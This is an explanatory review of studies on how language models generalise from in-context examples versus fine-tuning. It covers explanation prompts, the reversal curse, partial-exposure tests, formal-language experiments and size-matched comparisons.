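Explanations were the most effective way to steer the instruction-tuned GPT-3, and they can also help when the query differs from the demonstrations. In *Exploring Explanations Improves the Robustness of In-Context Learning*, Honda and Oka (2025) compared three kinds of prompt with eight demonstrations each. The first gave labels without explanations, and the second added an explanation of the correct label, following a method by He and colleagues (2024). In the third, each demonstration contained an argument for every possible label before giving the correct one,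 and the model had to write an argument for every possible label of the query before choosing one.

The tasks were to decide whether one sentence follows from another and whether two sentences mean the same. Two test sets matched the demonstrations, and eight contained examples meant to defeat superficial strategies. The table gives each model's average accuracy over the two groups, for the first and third kinds of prompt:

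| Model | Shifted, labels only (%) | Shifted, all labels explained (%) | Matching, labels only (%) | Matching, all labels explained (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 72.3 | 77.2 | 87.3 | 84.6 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 74.4 | 76.3 | 86.4 | 81.7 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 68.7 | 75.3 | 84.1 | 82.8 |
| Phi-4 14B | 70.3 | 74.8 | 83.3 | 75.6 |
| DeepSeek-R1 8B | 58.9 | 62.0 | 66.9 | 70.1 |

With model-written explanations, all five models improved on the shifted sets, but four lost accuracy on the matching ones. Honda and Oka think that patterns in the demonstrations are a good guide when the query comes from the same source, and that the explanations draw attention away from those patterns. Phi-4 lost more on matching data than it gained on shifted data, so the explanations are worth using only if you expect a shift.

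They also compared explanations with a method that picks varied, relevant demonstrations for each query from a collection of up to 44,000. For GPT-4o, this method raised the average on the shifted sets by only about 1 point, although it beat the explanations on pairs of similar sentences with different meanings. It also requires far more labelled data than eight demonstrations with explanations.

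Part of the benefit comes from letting the model reason before it answers. On the three hardest test sets, GPT-4o did about as well with plain demonstrations and a request to think step by step as with demonstrations that explained each correct label. Explanations for all labels added roughly 2 points. Asking GPT-4o to consider every label without demonstrating how did not produce this gain, because it often wrote a general step-by-step answer instead of arguing for each label in turn.

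## Does learning from context generalise differently from fine-tuning?

Language models often generalise further from new facts in a prompt than from the same facts in fine-tuning data, particularly when a question reverses or combines the facts. For classification and pattern recognition, fine-tuning generalises better than in-context learning, or about as well, in most comparisons using the same model.

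### Rules and similarity to examples

Chan, Dasgupta and colleagues (2022), in *Transformers generalize differently from information stored in context vs weights*, used a test in which a simple rule and similarity to the examples lead to different answers. Applied to the review task, the learner would see three kinds of example:

- Positive restaurant reviews with the label 1.
- Positive film reviews with the label 1.
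- Negative film reviews with the label 0.

The query is a negative restaurant review. Sentiment explains every label, but topic does not, because film reviews occur with both labels. A rule-based learner therefore ignores topic and answers 0. An exemplar-based learner compares the query with the examples on every feature. The query shares its topic with the positive restaurant reviews and its sentiment with the negative film reviews, so this learner is equally likely to answer 1 or 0. The test is called "partial exposure" because the learner has seen restaurant reviews with only one sentiment. *Distinguishing rule- and exemplar-based generalization in learning systems* (2021) introduced the test and reports that people typically follow the rule.

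Chan and colleagues first trained small transformers on artificial data. To test learning from weights, they kept the labels fixed throughout training, and the transformers always followed the rule. To test learning from context, they changed the labels in every training sequence, so the transformers had to learn them from the twelve examples in the context. These transformers chose the two possible labels equally often, as an exemplar-based learner would. Adding layers did not change this, but training on sequences that required the rule did.

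Chan and colleagues then gave a language model with 70 billion parameters the same kind of test, using words for colours and shapes as features and nonsense words as labels. The model already preferred to classify by colour, so they compared its answers with the ones it gave to control prompts in which neither feature was more informative. It relied on the informative feature more than in the control, so its in-context learning was partly rule-based. A model with 7 billion parameters was less rule-based, and one with 1 billion was hardly rule-based at all. They suggest that larger models pick up this tendency from the rule-like structure of language. They did not test what the language models learned through their weights, so they demonstrated the contrast between weights and context only for small transformers.

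### The reversal curse

Fine-tuning can be a less flexible way to learn facts than learning from context. In *The Reversal Curse*, Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned GPT-3 on invented statements such as "Uriah Hawthorne is the composer of *Abyssal Melodies*". Each set had 30 facts, with 30 paraphrases of each. The name always came before the description in one set, and the description came first in another.

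| Order in the training sentences | Questions in the same order (%) | Questions in the reverse order (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Name, then description | 50.0 | 0.0 |
| Description, then name | 96.7 | 0.1 |

After training on sentences that put a person's name before their description, the model was no more likely to give the correct name than a random one when asked who fitted the description. Using a larger dataset, changing the model size and adding facts stated in both orders did not help. But when "A is B" is in the prompt, a model such as GPT-4 can easily infer "B is A". The failure therefore differs from feature distortion, in which fine-tuning damages an ability the model already had.

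GPT-4 also seemed to have the problem with real facts. It could name a celebrity's parent 79% of the time, but when given those parents, it could identify the celebrity only 33% of the time. This evidence is weaker, because nobody outside OpenAI knows how often each order occurred in pretraining, and the company may have trained GPT-4 to withhold information about individuals.

The training objective is one cause of the reversal curse. *An Analysis and Mitigation of the Reversal Curse* (2023) reports that GLM, which has a different training objective from Llama, was about 80% accurate on one reversal task, while Llama scored 0%. A new fine-tuning method raised Llama's accuracy by about 70 points. In *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse*, Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues (2024) changed the data instead. They trained models on each text both forwards and backwards, keeping names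 and other chosen phrases intact, and the models did much better on reversed questions.

### The same invented facts in a prompt and in the weights

Lampinen, Chaudhry and colleagues (2025), in *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning*, compared the two methods more systematically. They either fine-tuned Gemini 1.5 Flash, a Google model from 2024, on a set of documents or put the documents in its prompt. They tested the model with multiple-choice questions and scored the probability it gave to each answer.

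The datasets used invented people or nonsense words to keep knowledge from pretraining out of the results. The largest described 110 categories of animals and objects in 2,200 short articles. It kept the real-world relationships between categories but replaced their names, so "dogs" became "gruds" and "mammals" became "abmes". The model therefore had to learn from the articles that gruds are a type of abme before it could infer that abmes include gruds.

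| Data | What the question required | Advantage of in-context learning |
|---|---|---|
| Invented celebrities from Berglund and colleagues | Reversing a description | Near-perfect accuracy, compared with near zero |
| Comparisons such as "femp are more dangerous than glon" | Reversing a comparison | Smaller but noticeable |
| Pairs such as "All glon are yomp. All troff are glon." | Inferring "All troff are yomp" | Large |
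| Articles about animals and objects | Recognising a rephrased fact | Some |
| The same articles | Reversing or combining facts | Larger than for rephrased facts |
| The same articles | Inferring the properties of a category from its parent category alone | Minimal |

The fine-tuned model scored near zero on the celebrities, although guessing among the four names in each question would give 25%. It had learned which names tend to follow descriptions, so it always selected names that had come at the end of training sentences, whatever the description.

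Fine-tuning gave better-than-chance accuracy on reversals in the articles, even without extra training data. Lampinen and colleagues suggest that the model could reach the answer indirectly through other facts. For example, a model that has learned that birds include eagles and that eagles have wings may associate eagles with birds in both directions. Fine-tuning also had some success on the pairs of statements, perhaps because word associations lead to the right conclusion in some of them.

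### Adding inferences to the training data

If a model can draw an inference in context, a developer can have it write the inference down and then train on that text. Lampinen and colleagues did this in two ways. In the local version, a language model rephrased and reversed each sentence separately. In the global version, it was given the entire training set and one document from it, and wrote out what followed from that document and the others. For example, it could infer "gruds are rony" from "gruds are abmes" in one article and "abmes are rony" in another.

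Fine-tuning on the enlarged data brought accuracy close to that of in-context learning on the celebrity reversals, and often above it on the articles. The enlarged data contained the same facts, so the gap came from how the training data presented them. The method requires extra computation before training but none when a user asks a question, whereas in-context learning requires the model to process the documents for each question unless it can reuse earlier processing.

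### Why might weights be less flexible?

*Latent learning* (Lampinen, Engelcke and colleagues, 2025) proposes that training on a task stores information mainly in the form that the task needs. Suppose a model is trained on the document "Plato taught Aristotle" with the question "Who did Plato teach?". This rewards the model for answering "Aristotle", but not for answering "Who taught Aristotle?", although the document contains that information too. If the document is in the prompt when a user asks the second question, the model can read it with that question in view.

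*Latent learning* tested this idea by giving a model an "oracle" that put the relevant earlier document back in its context during both training and testing. This improved performance on many tasks where learning through the weights alone had failed. The model learned to use retrieved documents best when its training included examples in which earlier parts of a text helped with later ones. But the oracle always retrieved the relevant document, so the test doesn't show how well a real search system would do. The paper also acknowledges studies in which models did use facts from training in new ways, though usually with low accuracy.

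Chlon and Huang (2026), in *When Thoughts Become Memory*, offer a way to measure where the information gets lost. They count how many bits a prompt or a fine-tuning run saves when the model predicts the answer to a new question, and prove that on average

bits saved = information stored about the answer + prior repair − decoding loss

Prior repair is the gain from learning how common each answer is overall. Decoding loss is information in the weights or the context that the model fails to use.

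Suppose four names are equally likely, so an uninformed model needs 2 bits to identify the right one. After fine-tuning, the model can describe each person when given their name. Asking about all four names would therefore reveal the right one, so the weights store the full 2 bits. If the model still assigns each name a probability of 25% when given the description, the decoding loss is 2 bits and training has saved nothing. If the sentence is in the prompt and the model assigns the right name a probability of 95%, the prompt saves 1.93 bits. Prior repair is zero because the model already assigned the names equal probabilities.

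The formula holds for any model, so it can show where the loss occurs but not why training produces it. Chlon and Huang tested their methods on GPT-2 and on small models for other kinds of data. They did not study the reversal curse.

### Formal languages

*Fine-tuning vs. In-context Learning in Large Language Models* compared the two methods on formal languages, which involve no facts or meanings, and found that they did about equally well under shift. The languages come from grammars that start with one symbol and repeatedly replace symbols with others. One rule replaces a symbol with "3 1" half the time and "1 2 3" the other half. The researchers combined two such grammars with three alphabets (digits, Latin letters and tokens that rarely occur in pretraining) to make six languages. They tested 18 open models with 0.5 to 13 billion parameters and no instruction tuning.

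A model's average probability for valid strings is a poor measure of learning, because its probability for strings that break the rules rises too. The researchers therefore changed one token in each valid string to make an invalid one, and checked whether the model gave the valid strings higher probabilities. Their score, AUC, is the chance that a randomly chosen valid string gets a higher probability per token than a randomly chosen invalid one. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and a score of 1 means that every valid string got a higher probability per token than every invalid one.

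With enough examples, such as 512, fine-tuning brought every model above 0.99. With up to 32 examples in the prompt, in-context learning averaged from 0.59 for the Llama 3 family to 0.78 for Qwen and Mistral. Fine-tuning also did better in most models when both methods had the same number of examples. The researchers then changed one to five rules of the grammar, and both methods worked well only on the closest of the new languages.

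To compare inductive biases, they measured how strongly the two methods agreed about which test strings were easy to predict. The correlation was positive but below 0.8, and it tended to fall as the number of examples grew. They conclude that the biases are often similar while a model has only partly learned a language, and then diverge. The early agreement may also occur because both methods start from the same pretrained weights, and their predictions may mostly reflect pretraining when neither has learned much yet. Unlike the partial-exposure test, a correlation also does not show which rule each method follows.

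### Comparisons matched for model size

Earlier claims that in-context learning is more robust than fine-tuning often relied on comparing a very large prompted model with a much smaller fine-tuned one. In one case, GPT-3 had 500 times as many parameters as the fine-tuned model. *Few-shot Fine-tuning vs. In-context Learning* (Mosbach, Pimentel and colleagues, 2023) instead compared the two methods on the same OPT models, with the same number of examples.

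The models had to decide whether one sentence follows from another. The examples came from RTE or MNLI, two ordinary datasets for this task, and the shifted test from HANS, which contains pairs designed to expose shortcuts. For instance, "The judge who saw the lawyer slept" contains the words "the lawyer slept" but does not imply that the lawyer slept. The table shows how many percentage points fine-tuning was ahead on HANS with 16 examples:

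| Parameters | Examples from RTE | Examples from MNLI |
|---|---|---|
| 1.3 billion | 2 | 1 |
| 2.7 billion | 3 | 1 |
| 6.7 billion | 12 | 9 |
| 13 billion | 11 | 8 |
| 30 billion | −2 | 0 |

Fine-tuning's lead at 6.7 and 13 billion parameters partly reflects weak in-context learning. When prompted with MNLI examples, only the 30-billion-parameter model generalised well to HANS, and it did so in only four of ten runs. In Pythia, a second family of models, fine-tuning was ahead by 6 points at 12 billion parameters.

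Mosbach and colleagues also conclude that fine-tuning is better in the largest OPT model, which the table does not show. The table uses the version of each fine-tuned model that was most accurate on the reference data. Fine-tuning did better when the researchers instead chose the version by its accuracy on HANS. They found that 50 HANS examples were enough for this choice, but a developer who doesn't know what shift to expect has no such examples.

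### Variation between prompted models

In-context learning can give very different results depending on the model. Mueller, Webson and colleagues (2023), in *In-context Learning Generalizes, But Not Always Robustly*, gave ten models up to eight examples of two grammatical tasks. The first was forming questions, using either a linear rule (move the first auxiliary verb) or a hierarchical one. The second was changing verbs from past to present. In "The dog near the cats slept", the verb should become "sleeps" to agree with "dog", but a model that relies on the nearest noun would write "sleep". In each task, the examples in the prompt fitted both rules.

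Eight of the models learned the tasks well enough to handle new cases like the examples. Their accuracy varied widely on cases where only the correct grammatical rule gave the right answer, and size did not explain the differences. CodeLlama with 34 billion parameters did better at forming questions than Llama 2 with 70 billion. CodeLlama is a version of Llama 2 with much more training on computer code, and models trained on a lot of code generally did better. Mueller and colleagues suggest that learning the nested structure of code prepares a model for similar structure in sentences. This is plausible, but the CodeLlama they used also had instruction tuning, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of code.

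They also tested the models on HANS, giving them eight examples from MNLI. In some tests, they added a description of each sentence's structure for the model to imitate before answering. On HANS, a model that relies on shared words does well when the second sentence follows from the first and badly when it does not.

| Model | Follows, plain (%) | Follows, with description (%) | Does not follow, plain (%) | Does not follow, with description (%) |
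|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 (text-davinci-001) | 56 | 99 | 82 | 2 |
| GPT-3.5 (text-davinci-002) | 72 | 97 | 91 | 57 |
| GPT-4 | 97 | 97 | 64 | 58 |
| Llama 2 70B | 94 | 98 | 68 | 51 |
| CodeLlama 34B | 89 | 68 | 69 | 79 |

The descriptions made most models more likely to answer that the second sentence follows from the first, whether or not it does. Honda and Oka's explanations, which argued for each possible label, improved accuracy on similar tests. Asking a model to write more before it answers is therefore not enough to prevent shortcuts, and may encourage them.

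Mueller and colleagues cite earlier work in which larger and deeper models usually followed sentence structure more after fine-tuning. They did not find this trend for in-context learning. However, they did not fine-tune any models themselves, and the earlier work used other models, so this is only indirect evidence that the two methods differ.

### What could reconcile the results?

Experiments directly support some of the causes. Adding inferences to the training data closed most of the gap on reversals, so how the facts are presented matters. Familiar words also matter, especially for in-context learning, which became much less accurate when Lampinen and colleagues replaced the celebrities' names with nonsense. In the formal languages, in-context learning did worst on the rare tokens.

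In another of their experiments, Gemini learned an invented procedure for transforming mathematical expressions. In-context learning was better with few examples but hardly improved with more, while fine-tuning kept improving. Chlon and Huang found a similar pattern when predicting air pressure around aircraft wings. With 128 designs, a trained model beat an in-context learner in every run, but with 32, the in-context learner did better in two of three runs. Their evidence is weaker because the two learners were different models.

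Model size probably matters too. With Gemini 1.5 Flash-8B, a smaller model, in-context learning did worse than ordinary fine-tuning on some questions about the articles, including those that required combining facts. The two Gemini models may differ in more than size, but the OPT results also show weak in-context learning in smaller models. None of these comparisons used a language model released after 2024, so it is unclear how large the gap is in current models.

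The results probably differ because the studies tested different types of generalisation, though none of them tested this explanation directly. In the reversal and syllogism tests, the documents logically imply the answer, so a model has an advantage if it can read them when it answers the question. Strings from one grammar do not imply the changed rules of another, so neither method can work out those rules. If this explanation is right, putting documents in the prompt is better for drawing conclusions from them, while fine-tuning may be better for a fixed task with many labelled examples.

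Context length limits how much data a prompt can hold. OPT accepts only 2,048 tokens, too few for 32 examples from RTE. Gemini 1.5 Flash accepts far more, but Lampinen and colleagues found that longer prompts caused interference, so for the largest datasets they put only an eighth of the documents in the prompt. This removed limited information because many facts appeared in several documents, but in-context learning and fine-tuning did not receive exactly the same data.

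Even with identical examples, a fair comparison depends on how long the model is fine-tuned. Mosbach and colleagues trained for 40 passes through the data, and the formal-language study used the best of 50. The formal-language study points out that some earlier studies that favoured in-context learning trained for only one to five passes, including Awadalla and colleagues' work on question answering, which used two to five. Part of the advantage those studies reported for in-context learning may therefore come from too little fine-tuning.
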